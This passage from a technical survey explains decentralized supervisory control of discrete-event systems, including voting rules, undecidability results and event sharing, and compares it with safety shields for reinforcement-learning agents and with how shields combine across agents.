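After s₀, supervisor 2 is certain that c is illegal. When supervisor 1 has narrowed the possibilities to s₀ and s₁, it can vote to enable c, provided that a vote to disable cast with certainty overrides its own. When supervisor 2 has narrowed the possibilities to s₁ and s₂, it can then vote to disable c, provided that supervisor 1's vote after s₁ overrides its own. Each step along the chain adds another level, and the vote with the lowest level wins.

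Ratnesh Kumar and Shigemasa Takai developed this idea into a general architecture with N levels of inference. No fixed N is enough for every problem. In the chain, each uncertain vote is wrong for one of the two strings it covers, so a vote with a strictly lower level has to override it for that string. The levels must therefore keep falling along the chain until they reach a supervisor that is certain. If supervisors are certain only at the ends of the chain, the number of levels needed in the middle grows with the chain's length.

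Yin describes a test for this architecture that combines N copies of the supervisors' information. However, Ritsuka and Rudie (2022) write in *A Uniform Approach to Compare Architectures in Decentralized Discrete-Event Systems* that Kumar and Takai's work no longer provides a computable condition for solvability. The two statements are compatible if Yin means a fixed N and Ritsuka and Rudie mean an unlimited one.

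### Choosing which events to share

If no supervisor is ever certain, inference cannot begin, but the designer can let the supervisors communicate. To decide what they should communicate, Ricker and Rudie suggest comparing what each supervisor knows alone with what they would know together.

Suppose supervisor 1 observes and controls a and c, while supervisor 2 observes and controls b and d. The plant can generate aac, abc, bac and bbd, and c is legal only after ab. Only supervisor 1 can disable c, but it observes just a after both ab and ba. If supervisor 2 reports each b as it occurs, supervisor 1 can distinguish them, and the supervisors can achieve the requirement exactly.

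In *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication*, Komenda and Masopust show how to choose the shared events so that the result is co-observable by construction. They add events to the supervisors' alphabets until the requirement K is separable, meaning that K equals the parallel composition of its projections onto those alphabets. This is the same idea as using a coordinator's events to divide a requirement. The designer then synthesizes a supervisor for each alphabet from the projected plant and the projected requirement.

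To see why this gives co-observability, assume each supervisor observes every event in its enlarged alphabet, and the local languages R₁ and R₂ are closed. Suppose s belongs to R₁ ‖ R₂ but sσ does not. Then the projection of sσ lies outside one of the local languages, say R₁. The event σ must be in supervisor 1's alphabet, since otherwise s and sσ would have the same projection. Supervisor 1's observations are therefore enough to determine that σ is illegal.

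Supervisor 1 must also be able to act on this. Komenda and Masopust assume that a supervisor can disable every controllable event it observes. If it cannot physically disable an event, it can send a request to a supervisor that can. The argument also requires the local languages to be nonconflicting if they are not closed.

For closed languages and full observation, the result is as permissive as a single supervisor for the whole system if the plant is also separable and every shared event is controllable. The example satisfies both conditions, since the only shared event is b.

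Replacing K with a maximal separable sublanguage would avoid communication, but Komenda and Masopust cite a proof by Lin and colleagues that no algorithm can find one in general. Adding enough events always works, though finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard, as it was for coordinators.

Events can be sent to only some of the supervisors. Komenda and Masopust give an example with four supervisors that initially observe {a, e}, {b, e}, {c, f} and {d, f}. A smallest common set is {a, c, e, f}, and broadcasting it adds ten observations in total. Sharing only f between the first two supervisors and the last two, a within the first pair, and c within the second adds just four, and the requirement is still separable.

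The method treats a report as if the receiving supervisor had itself observed the event. In the example with c, supervisor 1 must therefore receive the report of b before it next decides about c. If the report can arrive late, the supervisor may again confuse ab with ba.

### Dividing up a finished supervisor

In Kai Cai and Wonham's method, supervisor localization, the designer first computes one supervisor for the whole system and then derives a local controller for each agent from it. Together, the local controllers must exert the same control as the original supervisor. The designer therefore doesn't need to check whether a decentralized solution exists, as long as the agents can communicate the events that their controllers need.

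For example, a single supervisor enforcing both resource rules for the two users who need A and B in opposite orders has five states. The only decision that matters for user 1 is when to disable a₁, the event in which user 1 takes A, and the supervisor disables it whenever user 2 holds anything. User 1's local controller therefore needs only two states, "user 2 is idle" and "user 2 is busy", and user 2 has to report b₂, when it takes its first resource, and r₂, when it releases both. User 2's controller is the mirror image. Together, the two controllers prevent the deadlock as the five-state supervisor does.

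*Supervisor Localization of Discrete-Event Systems based on State Tree Structures* (2013) defines each local controller's event set explicitly, because these sets determine which agents have to communicate.

The main difficulty is the first step, since a single supervisor may be too large to compute. The 2013 version addresses this with state tree structures, which represent the system's states as a hierarchy. It replaces each local automaton with a state tracker and a set of functions that decide which events to enable. Localization can make control simpler to carry out, but it still requires global synthesis.

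### What an algorithm can decide

If communication is impossible, the designer needs to know whether a decentralized solution exists. Whether this is decidable depends on exactly what the designer asks for. Rohloff and Lafortune (2003), in *Recent Results on Computational Issues in Supervisory Control*, set out the decidable and undecidable cases for finite automata and the conjunctive rule. In the table, L is everything that can occur under supervision, and M is the set of completed tasks.

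| Given languages | What the supervisors must achieve | Number of supervisors | Can an algorithm decide whether they exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E ⊆ Lₘ(G) | M = E, without blocking | any fixed number | yes |
| A ⊆ E ⊆ L(G), both closed | A ⊆ L ⊆ E, blocking allowed | any fixed number | yes |
| E ⊆ Lₘ(G) | M ⊆ E, without blocking | one | yes |
| A ⊆ E ⊆ Lₘ(G) | A ⊆ M ⊆ E, without blocking | two | no |

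For an exact language, an algorithm can test controllability, co-observability and the marking equation. For a closed range, it only has to check whether the smallest closed, controllable and co-observable language that contains A lies within E. With one supervisor, an algorithm can compute the union of all nonblocking solutions within E and so decide whether any exist.

Neither shortcut works when two supervisors must stay within a range and also avoid blocking. The smallest language that contains A may have a dead end, so the supervisors may need to allow more behaviour to give a way out. There may be many ways out, and each may affect what the supervisors can distinguish later.

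The standard references for this undecidability result are papers by Stavros Tripakis in 2004 and John Thistle in 2005. Rohloff and Lafortune describe two proofs. One starts from the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops). The other starts from Post's correspondence problem (whether one can arrange copies of given pairs of strings so that the first members and the second members spell out the same text). The second proof assumes that A is empty, so the problem is undecidable even when the system must only stay within E and always be able to complete some task.

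A program can still eventually find a solution, if one exists, by testing all pairs of finite supervisors in order of size. But no general formula gives the size at which the program can stop and conclude that no solution exists.

A problem can be undecidable even with a central decision-maker. In another example from Tripakis's work, described by Yin, two observers each send their entire observation history to a centre, which must determine whether the string that occurred belongs to a language K. No algorithm can decide in general whether the two histories always contain enough information to determine this. The centre receives no record of how the events in the two histories interleaved, so it cannot tell ab from ba if one observer records only a and the other only b. Reports that arrive as events occur would preserve this order.

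### Exclusive-or votes

Yin's June 2026 preprint shows that a much smaller change also leads to undecidability. Each of two supervisors casts a one-bit vote, and the system enables an event exactly when the votes differ, which is the exclusive-or rule (⊕).

There are sixteen ways to combine two one-bit votes. Six ignore at least one supervisor's vote, and eight are the conjunctive or disjunctive rule with the votes relabelled. The remaining two are exclusive-or and its opposite. So exclusive-or is the only essentially different rule, and it can solve problems that the conjunctive and disjunctive rules cannot.

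Suppose a and b are uncontrollable and each may occur once, in either order. Supervisor 1 observes a, supervisor 2 observes b, and both can disable c. Event c is legal only if exactly one of a and b has occurred. Each supervisor votes 1 if it has observed its own event and 0 otherwise:

| Events so far | c | Supervisor 1 | Supervisor 2 | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | illegal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
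| a | legal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b | legal | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ab or ba | illegal | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The conjunctive rule fails here because, at the start, neither supervisor can tell that c is illegal. The disjunctive rule fails because, after a, neither can tell that c is legal. Supervisor 1 does not know whether b has also occurred, and supervisor 2 does not know whether a has. More levels of inference do not help because neither supervisor is ever certain about c, so the chain of inference has no starting point.

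The supervisors could also solve the problem by sending longer messages. In the intersection-based architectures that Yin describes, each supervisor sends the set of states that the plant may be in. If the model merges ab and ba into one state, the two sets in this example always have exactly one state in common. According to Yin, intersection-based and inference-based architectures can each solve problems that the other cannot. Research on intersection-based architectures continued into 2025.

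The conjunctive rule can also solve problems that exclusive-or cannot. In the same plant, suppose c is legal only at the start. The conjunctive rule works because each supervisor can disable c after its own event. Under exclusive-or, the votes must differ at the start to enable c and agree once a has occurred, so observing a must change supervisor 1's vote. Observing b must change supervisor 2's vote for the same reason. After both events, both votes have changed, so they differ again and wrongly enable c.

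Ritsuka and Rudie give a general way to compare voting rules. One rule can solve every problem that a second rule can if and only if each supervisor can translate its votes from the second rule to the first, without seeing the other votes, so that every combination of votes keeps its result. Before this, to show that two rules were incomparable, researchers had to find a problem that only the first could solve and another that only the second could. They took five years to establish this for the conjunctive and disjunctive rules.

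Exclusive-or also has a simple test when the plant has finitely many strings. The test uses a graph with a point for each observation that each supervisor can make. For each string after which c is possible, a line joins the two observations the string produces. The votes at the ends of a line must differ if c is legal after the string and agree if it is illegal. Suitable votes exist exactly when no closed loop contains an odd number of lines for legal cases. In the example where exactly one of a and b makes c legal, the four lines form one loop with two legal cases, so the votes exist.

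Most plants with cycles can generate infinitely many strings, and their loops can be arbitrarily long. Yin's proof uses this to encode an undecidable problem.

### From rewriting words to casting votes

Yin's central problem is the following. Given a finite automaton G, a regular language K ⊆ L(G) and the events that each of two observers can observe, decide whether there are one-bit votes S₁ and S₂ such that, for every s in L(G),

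s ∈ K if and only if S₁(P₁(s)) ⊕ S₂(P₂(s)) = 1.

S₁ and S₂ may be any functions of the observations, even functions that no finite automaton can compute.

The proof starts from the Thue word problem. A Thue system is a finite list of rules that allow one piece of a word to replace another, in either direction. For example, if ab and ba are interchangeable, and so are c and bb, then abc can become bac and then babb. The problem is to decide whether the rules can turn a given word α into a given word β, and no algorithm can do this for every system.

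Yin turns the rules into a plant. An initial event that neither observer can detect selects a branch. The plant then spells out one word to observer 1 and one word to observer 2, using a separate copy of each letter for each observer. It ends with a signal that both observe. There are three kinds of branch:

- **Identity:** both observers receive the same word w, which may be any word. These strings are outside K, so the two votes must agree. Their common value is C(w).
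- **Rewriting:** for a rule that exchanges l and r, observer 1 receives xly and observer 2 receives xry, where x and y may be any words. These strings are also outside K, so C(xly) = C(xry).
- **Separation:** observer 1 receives α and observer 2 receives β. This is the only string in K, so C(α) ≠ C(β).

If the rules can turn α into β, C must stay the same at every step from α to β, but the separation branch requires it to change, so no suitable votes exist. If the rules cannot turn α into β, each observer can vote 0 for every word that α can become and 1 for every other word. Both observers vote 0 until the final signal. These votes satisfy all three kinds of branch, so suitable votes exist exactly when α cannot become β. An algorithm that decided whether suitable votes exist would therefore solve the Thue word problem.

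Yin carries the result over to supervisory control by adding an event that both supervisors control. The event can occur after any string of G and is legal exactly after strings in K. It is therefore undecidable under the exclusive-or rule whether two supervisors can exactly achieve a given closed language. Under the conjunctive rule, the same problem is solvable in polynomial time.

The paper is a preprint, but its main argument is short enough to check by hand. One detail needs repair, because Yin requires a deterministic automaton, while in a rewriting branch the same letter can lead to different states depending on whether it continues x or begins l. Adding an unobservable event before l fixes this without changing what either observer receives.

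The argument fails under the conjunctive rule because a string outside K then needs only at least one vote of 0, so the identity branches no longer force the observers to agree on every word. Observer 1 can vote 1 for α alone, and observer 2 for β alone. This works unless α and β are the same word or a single rewriting step links them in the direction the plant encodes, and an algorithm can easily check both exceptions. Under the disjunctive rule, the identity branches force every vote at the final signal to be 0, so the separation branch can never succeed. The answer is therefore always no, and the problem is again trivial to decide.

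Yin attributes the difference to monotonicity. Under a monotone rule, changing a vote from "disable" to "enable" can never turn the result from "enable" to "disable". The conjunctive and disjunctive rules are monotone, but exclusive-or isn't. It is still open whether monotonicity also guarantees decidability for rules with more than two possible votes.

The theorem also depends on fixing the voting rule in advance. Yin writes that the general problem is equivalent to one in which the designer may also choose the rule, but the proof does not establish this. In the constructed plant, a designer who could choose the rule would use the conjunctive one, except in the few cases where it fails.

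Limiting each supervisor's memory restores decidability, because it leaves only finitely many pairs of supervisors to try, although trying them all soon becomes impractical. Ritsuka and Rudie note that for rules where no algorithm can decide whether a solution exists, a designer can still propose particular finite supervisors and verify that they work.

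## How a shield differs from a supervisor

A shield is a synthesized component placed between a system and an unverified controller. It removes or replaces any of the controller's actions that could lead to a violation of a safety requirement, and leaves the rest alone. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea for hardware designs too complex to check in full. Earlier methods of enforcing requirements at run time halted the program or held back its actions until they proved harmless. A circuit must produce an output at every step, so Bloem and colleagues required the shield to correct a bad output at once. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

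### From a model to a list of safe actions

To compute a shield for a learning agent, the designer starts with two automata. One represents the safety requirement, and the other, called the abstraction, describes which observations can follow which actions. The abstraction needs no probabilities or rewards and can be much coarser than the environment, as long as it allows everything the environment can do.

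Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Every second, the agent sets the inlet valve to open or closed. An open valve lets in one to two litres a second, and up to one litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve has to keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run dry. Nobody knows how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, so the agent has to learn it.

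The product of the two automata is a safety game. In each round, the environment picks an observation l, the agent picks an action a, and the game moves from state g to state δ(g, l, a). The agent wins if play never enters an unsafe state. It also wins if the environment does something the abstraction excludes, so the guarantee covers only environments that fit the abstraction.

The winning region W is the set of states from which the agent has a strategy that always wins. An algorithm can find it by starting with the set W₀ of all safe states and repeatedly computing

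Wⱼ₊₁ = {g ∈ Wⱼ : for every l there is an a with δ(g, l, a) ∈ Wⱼ}

until nothing changes. In state g, after observation l, the shield allows the actions

A(g, l) = {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}.

The game for the tank has 602 states, most of them winning. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six litres while nothing flows out. It forbids closing the valve when the tank holds less than four litres, because the tank could lose three litres before the valve may open again. A monitor that only checked the current level against the limits would intervene too late.

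A preemptive shield gives the agent the list A(g, l) of safe actions before the agent chooses. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and substitutes a safe action if the choice is not on the list. The agent can also submit a ranking of actions, and the shield then executes the highest-ranked safe one. With a post-posed shield, the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

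Alshiekh and colleagues prove that these shields forbid no more than they must. For every forbidden action, the proof constructs an environment that fits the abstraction and in which taking that action gives a violation positive probability, whatever the agent does afterwards. The shields are therefore maximally permissive with respect to a model, as in supervisory control. However, *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) shows that when an agent can try again after a refusal, the most permissive supervisor need not be the one that interrupts it least.

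### The same computation as K↑

A safety game can be rewritten as an ordinary supervisory control problem. Let observations and actions alternate as events of a plant, and mark the initial state and every state in which the agent has just acted. The two frameworks then correspond as follows:

| Safety game | Supervisory control |
|---|---|
| observation | uncontrollable event |
| action | controllable event |
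| agent has just acted | marked state |
| winning region | states that survive the computation of K↑ |
| preemptive shield | maximally permissive supervisor |

In this plant, the algorithm for K↑ deletes a game state g if some observation leads to a position that is already deleted. It deletes the position after observation l if every action there leads to a deleted game state, because no path to a marked state remains. Together, these two rules are the formula for Wⱼ₊₁. When the algorithm stops, every state still reachable in play is winning, and the supervisor enables exactly the actions in A(g, l).

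The safety game is easier to solve than the general problem. Bloem and colleagues cite a bound for it that is linear in the number of states and transitions. In the general problem, the algorithm for K↑ has to search again for paths to marked states after each round of deletions, because those paths may be long. In the translated game, the path is a single action, so the algorithm only has to keep count of the remaining actions.

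### Leaving the agent an action

The marking in this translation ensures that the agent always has an action left. Supervisory control doesn't require this for a pure safety requirement, so a supervisor may prevent the three-state machine from breaking down by never letting it start. A shield can't do this, and if the agent has no winning strategy from the initial state, no shield exists. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* about specifications that the environment can always force the system to violate.

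This matters when a designer combines shields. Suppose the water tank can hold at most six litres and must always contain at least one. One shield prevents overflow, another prevents the tank from running dry, and both enforce the three-second rule. At the start, the valve is closed and the tank contains three litres.

The overflow shield never allows the valve to open, because three seconds of inflow could add six litres to a tank that already contains at least one. The other shield requires the valve to open when another second with it closed could bring the level below one litre. Each shield always allows at least one action, but at that point no action is allowed by both.

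Two supervisors with the same lists would disable both "open" and "closed". The string of events would then end without violating either requirement, though water would keep running out of the real tank. Prefix-closed requirements never conflict, so an engineer could combine any number of safety supervisors without a further check. Shields lose this guarantee because, in the translation, their requirements include only strings that end after the agent has acted. Such requirements are not prefix-closed, so two of them can share a prefix without sharing any way to continue it.

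This problem disappears if the agent can wait and waiting is always safe. Waiting is safe only if the rest of the system cannot cause harm in the meantime. That is usually true for a robot standing in an empty corridor, but not for a car approaching a cliff.

### Replacing an action

A post-posed shield chooses an action and executes it, whereas a supervisor never makes an event happen. Bloem and colleagues illustrate this with traffic lights at a crossing between a highway and a farm road. The roads must not both have green at once, and both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. Green may pass from one road to the other only after both have had red.

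Suppose one shield enforces the rule against passing green directly from one road to the other, and a second shield takes its output and enforces the other two rules. The farm road has green, no emergency vehicle is near, and a faulty controller asks for green on both roads. The first shield allows this because green has not yet passed to the highway alone. The second shield has to change the output, and the small circuit that Bloem and colleagues give for its two rules keeps the highway green and turns the farm road red. Green then passes directly from the farm road to the highway, which violates the first shield's rule, although each shield is correct on its own.

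Two preemptive shields would have avoided this. Their lists share two outputs, red on both roads and green on the farm road only. Intersecting lists also gives the same result in either order, as it does for supervisors. When shields instead replace outputs one after another, the result can depend on their order and on which safe action each shield selects.

A supervisor and its plant always share the same history, because a disabled event never occurs. A shield replaces outputs instead, and the controller may receive no signal that its output was changed. After a correction, a shield of the 2015 kind can't be certain which legal output was intended. If the controller at the crossing outputs green for both roads, the intended output may have been to keep the farm road green or to turn both lights red. The shield tracks both possibilities until later outputs rule one out. For instance, if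 the next output is green for the highway alone, the shield assumes that the intended output was red for both.

Bloem and colleagues require the shield to stop altering outputs within k steps of a violation. If another violation occurs during this recovery period, the shield still enforces the safety requirement but no longer limits how far it departs from the controller's output. For the traffic lights, their program found a shield with k = 1 in a fraction of a second. In general, their bound on synthesis time is exponential in the number of states of the requirement, because the shield may have to track any set of possible states.

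### Acting at the same instant

In a synchronous product, private events of different components occur one at a time, so a supervisor can react between them. If two trains approach a bridge and only one may be on it, the supervisor enables entry for both trains until one enters, then disables it for the other.

Agents in a game played in rounds may choose their actions at the same time. Both trains can then enter in the same round, before the supervisor has an event to react to. The safe choices are the pairs of actions in which at least one train waits.

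A single shield for both trains can use this list of pairs, but two separate shields cannot if each has to give its own train a list without knowing what the other train will choose. One solution lets train 1 enter or wait and makes train 2 wait. Another does the reverse. Neither solution can allow more without making a collision possible, and neither allows everything the other allows, so there is no most permissive pair of shields. This is a simple case of Ramadge and Wonham's warning that an optimal supervisor may not exist when events can be simultaneous.

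Treating each combination of actions as one event restores a best solution, but the number of events grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰ joint actions, or about 9.8 million. The shield must also control the whole combination, as the traffic-light shield does when it sets the lights for both roads together.

### Safe play and finished tasks

In *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis*, Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues (2016) compare supervisors with the controllers that computer scientists compute from games. Their example is a coffee machine with a marked idle state and a busy state. Pressing the button (c) makes the machine busy. It can then grind (g) and brew (b) any number of times before delivering the coffee (r), which makes it idle again. The supervisor cannot disable the button, and pressing it has no effect while the machine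 is busy. The two permitted recipes are one grind followed by two brews, and two grinds followed by three brews.

After one grind, the supervisor enables both grinding and brewing, which leaves the choice of recipe open. A learning agent could make that choice, perhaps after finding out which coffee customers prefer. The supervisor must ensure that at least one recipe can still be completed.

A shield might allow an action that leaves the system unable to finish its task. Suppose the designer of a coffee machine writes the requirement as a list of safety rules, and the agent is allowed to wait. The rules are: brewing must follow grinding, grinding must not follow brewing, there may be at most two grinds and three brews, and the machine may deliver only a finished recipe. After one grind and two brews, a third brew breaks none of these rules, so the shield allows it. The machine then has too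 much brewing for one recipe and too little grinding for the other. The agent can wait and the customer can press the button forever without breaking a rule, but the machine will never deliver coffee again. A nonblocking supervisor disables the third brew because it makes delivery impossible.

Nonblocking does not guarantee that the machine will make coffee, because the agent may never choose a continuation that finishes the task. For example, the uncontrolled machine is nonblocking but could grind forever. A designer who wants every order to be filled has to impose a liveness requirement, which means that something good must eventually happen in every run.

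Liveness requirements generally have no most permissive solution. A supervisor for the coffee machine could limit the grinds per cup to any fixed number and then force the machine to brew and deliver. Each higher limit is more permissive, but removing the limit would allow endless grinding. Nonblocking avoids this problem because it requires only that delivery remain possible.

In standard reactive synthesis, the computer scientists' counterpart to supervisory control, any strategy that wins against every environment is a solution. To translate the basic supervisory control problem into this setting, Ehlers and colleagues add a model of the plant and require the strategy to be maximally permissive. Without maximal permissiveness, a translation may produce an unnecessarily strict supervisor. *ω-nonblocking supervisory control of discrete-event systems with infinite behavior* (2021) makes this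 criticism of an earlier method whose supervisors enable at most one controllable event at a time.

Ehlers and colleagues state the nonblocking condition in a logic that describes how runs can branch, because no single run shows whether another continuation was possible. Hausmann, Jha and Piterman show in *Games for Efficient Supervisor Synthesis* that a simpler kind of game, a Büchi game, is enough. The controller wins a Büchi game if play uses certain marked moves infinitely often. They represent each plant state by two positions. In the first, the environment either generates an uncontrollable event or passes the turn. In the second, the controller picks any event, even an uncontrollable one, or hands the turn back.

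The marked moves are the environment's uncontrollable events and all changes of turn at marked plant states. The controller therefore wins automatically if the environment keeps interrupting with its own events. If the interruptions stop, the controller has to steer the plant to a marked state. It may pick uncontrollable events to do so because nonblocking only requires that a path to a marked state exists. For a plant with n states and e events, this game formulation reduces the bound on synthesis time from order n²e, for Ramadge and Wonham's algorithm, to order n² or ne, whichever is larger.

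For processes that never terminate, the plant's model may contain a liveness assumption, such as that every breakdown is eventually followed by a repair. Majumdar and Schmuck explain in *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* (2020) that it is not enough to require the controller to meet the specification whenever the plant satisfies this assumption. A controller that can disable repairs can make the assumption false, and then it no longer has to meet the specification. They use obliging games, in which the controller must win and also leave the plant a way to satisfy its assumption. John Thistle had solved the control problem in 1995, but his algorithm was so hard to understand that, to their knowledge, nobody had implemented it.

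The naive translation fails only if the controller can make the assumption false. Schmuck, Moor and Majumdar (2019) call an assumption "non-falsifiable" if the controller cannot do this, in *On the relation between reactive synthesis and supervisory control of non-terminating processes*.

Research on shields has concentrated on safety, partly because a most permissive shield exists for safety requirements. A shield that intervenes only when a violation is certain is also no use for a typical liveness requirement. For example, the coffee machine may still deliver, however long it has been grinding. The shield in *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) therefore influences the agent before a violation is certain. The agent chooses its actions at random with learned probabilities, and the shield raises the probabilities of moves that make progress.

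The user can adjust how strongly the shield does this by changing a parameter while the system runs. In a simulated factory, a robot collects rewards but also has to keep returning to certain cells. A high setting makes it return more often, which might be useful when its battery is low, while a low setting keeps its behaviour closer to the learned policy. Anand and colleagues prove that if the robot can get from any state in the winning region to any other, a low enough setting brings its expected reward as close as desired to the best it could earn without a shield.

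## Composition results that reappear in shield synthesis

Designers split shields, as engineers split supervisors, because a shield for a whole system can take too long to compute and because agents in different places may have to act without consulting each other. Most research on combining shields dates from 2021 or later, so researchers can check its results against supervisory control theory, which is decades older.

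### Intersecting safety shields

If requirements only forbid things, supervisors that are computed separately and run together allow exactly what a single supervisor for all the requirements would allow. This guarantee does not hold for shields, because they must also leave the agent at least one action, as with the two shields for the water tank.

The same thing can happen to the two users who take resources A and B in opposite orders. Suppose one agent moves for both users and must make one move in every round. One shield lets only one user at a time hold A, and another does the same for B. Once user 1 has A and user 2 has B, the only possible moves are for user 1 to take B (b₁) or user 2 to take A (a₂). The shield for A allows only b₁ and the shield for B allows only a₂, so the intersection is empty.

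In supervisory control, this is a conflict. Suppose an event t opens each round and a nonempty string is complete only if it ends with a move. The string ta₁tb₂t is then a prefix of a complete string under each shield, but no complete string that both shields allow begins with it. Like separately computed supervisors, the shields fail only by allowing too much. Here they allow the second user to take a resource, which leads to the dead end.

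In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) prove that intersecting separate safety shields can permit too many actions but never too few, and use the result to protect a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. The robot observes a square region around itself, which their coarsest model divides into 400 cells. They compute one shield for each cell in advance, because any set of cells may contain obstacles and preparing a shield for every arrangement would take 2⁴⁰⁰ syntheses. When the robot sees which cells are blocked, the program intersects the corresponding shields and repeatedly removes dead ends until every remaining state has an action that is certain to lead to another remaining state.

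The result is the most permissive shield for the combined requirement, at least on the grid model. Removing the dead ends amounts to computing a coordinator. In the two-resource example, this removal deletes the deadlocked state and keeps the other five, as the two-state lock did.

Corsi and colleagues tested the method on 70 random navigation problems at each of three grid sizes. The advance computation took about 3 to 19 minutes. Updating the shield during a run was up to five times faster than computing a new one, but updates still averaged from a fraction of a second to a few seconds. The simulated robot makes a decision every tenth of a second, so the slower updates would take too long for a real robot.

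The results on conjunction assume fixed requirements, but the robot's requirement changes as it moves. A newly visible obstacle may leave the new shield with no safe action in the robot's current state. Corsi and colleagues handle this by treating everything outside the visible region as unsafe. Each shield can therefore keep the robot safe indefinitely within the region it was computed for, and the robot keeps its old shield until a new one covers its current state. The proof assumes that obstacles do not move.

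They also report that the robot sometimes got stuck in simulation. Their nonblocking condition requires only that some action always remain available, so a robot that circles forever satisfies it. The version in supervisory control would also require that the robot always be able to complete its task.

Supervisory control therefore already covers intersection, the possible conflict and its repair. The handover between shields is a separate contribution.

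### Shields for parts of a system

Local supervisors can replace a global one without loss if their models include enough of the events their requirements depend on. If the models leave out too much, the supervisors become too strict or may not exist. Shields for parts of a system have the same difficulty.

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Elsayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) divides the state space into regions and gives each region its own shield. To cross a border, an agent needs permission from one shield to leave and from the other to join, so crossing is an event that two supervisors control under the conjunctive rule. If the second shield refuses, the learning algorithm records a penalty and the agent stays where it is, which works only if staying is safe.

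A region's shield has little information about what is happening across the border. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that agents get stuck at borders because the shields reject safe moves. Missing information also made the conveyor's supervisor too strict, because its local model left out the receiving machine.

The 2023 paper merges the shields of agents that come close to each other. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, object that such shields look only a fixed number of steps ahead and so cannot guarantee safety indefinitely. Their method gives each agent a permanent shield, computed from a model of only what that agent observes.

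The main example is a line of ten cars. Learning agents drive the rear nine, and the environment drives the front one. Every second, each agent chooses to speed up, slow down or keep its speed. It observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance to that car, which must stay between 0 and 200 metres.

A car with another behind it cannot guarantee a safe gap to the car ahead on its own, because the car behind may hit it. Both cars would then be damaged and stop, and the car that was hit could no longer control the gap ahead. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let each car's shield assume that the car behind will never hit it, and the shield of the car behind guarantees this. The last car needs no such assumption because no car is behind it, so the argument can proceed from the back of the line to the front without circularity.

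In coordination control, Komenda and colleagues found that synthesizing local supervisors on an already supervised model gained nothing, because a supervisor never directly removes an uncontrollable event. Doing so does help in the car example, because the rear car's acceleration is uncontrollable for the front car but controllable for the rear car. The rear car's shield can therefore remove dangerous choices from the front car's model.

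In experiments by Brorholt and colleagues, distributed shields took far less time to synthesize than central ones. For three cars, they stopped synthesizing a central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. After they reduced the maximum gap from 200 to 50, the central shield took 78 minutes and the distributed one took 3 seconds. With the full range of gaps, a local shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine agents can use copies of it because their observations and requirements have the same form.

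Each shield restricts only its own car, so the shields also cannot conflict by allowing disjoint sets of actions. If every car has at least one allowed action, the cars have an allowed joint action. Finding suitable promises is difficult, and Brorholt and colleagues call it "an art" and leave it to the designer. Coordination control automates a related step with an algorithm that adds shared events until a requirement splits, although those events may require communication.

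In both fields, systems are easier to divide when their dependencies have no cycles. Goorden and colleagues showed that certain models without cyclic dependencies need no synthesis. In the line of cars, the shields prevent rear-end collisions, so a car's observations no longer depend on the car behind. The agents can then learn one after another, starting with the one that follows the front car, and each learns under the conditions it will later face.

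### One agent with several partial shields

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, split the shield of a single agent that cannot observe exactly where it is. A program tracks the set B of states that are consistent with the agent's actions and observations. It divides the state space into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid, and computes a sub-shield νᵢ for each part. The agent may take the actions in

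ν₁(B₁) ∩ … ∩ νₙ(Bₙ),

where Bᵢ contains the possible states in part i.

A single most permissive shield can exist here even when sensors are missing, because the agent knows its own actions and every controllable event is therefore observable. So the designer does not face the choice that arose in the laser room.

The sub-shields may still have no allowed action in common. Suppose the agent cannot tell whether it is in a cell of the left quadrant where only "left" is safe or a cell of the right quadrant where only "right" is safe. One sub-shield then allows only "left" and the other only "right". A single shield for the whole grid would have kept the agent from becoming uncertain in this way. Carr and colleagues prove that no allowed sequence of actions reaches an unsafe state, but not that an allowed action always remains. Conjunction of supervisors likewise guarantees safety but not progress.

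For a selection of their test models, the synthesis times were as follows. The time limit was 100,000 seconds, a little under 28 hours.

| Model | States in full model | Single shield | Sub-shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 10 × 10 grid | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 grid | 401 | timed out | 1,605 s |
| Evade, 8 × 8 grid | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Intercept, 16 × 16 grid | 49,235 | timed out | 4,601 s |

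In Obstacle, the agent must find an exit without entering a trap. In Evade, it must reach a door before a faster robot catches it, and in Intercept, it must catch a robot before the robot escapes.

Carr and colleagues say that their method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods do. Their state counts show an increase of about five times, from 10,368 states in the largest model for which they computed a single shield to 49,235 in the largest model of known size that they handled with sub-shields. They also solved a larger version of Evade, but could not count its states before the time limit. Counting the possible sets B instead might give a larger factor, because the number of those sets can grow exponentially with the number of states.

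They then trained agents with and without shields:

| | Violations during learning | Violations afterwards | Successful runs during learning | Successful runs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No shield** | 3,153 | 1,023 | 25% | 40% |
| **Single shield** | 0 | 0 | 90% | 95% |
| **Sub-shields** | 0 | 0 | 75% | 95% |

Sub-shields preserved safety but made the agent less likely to reach its goal while it was still learning.

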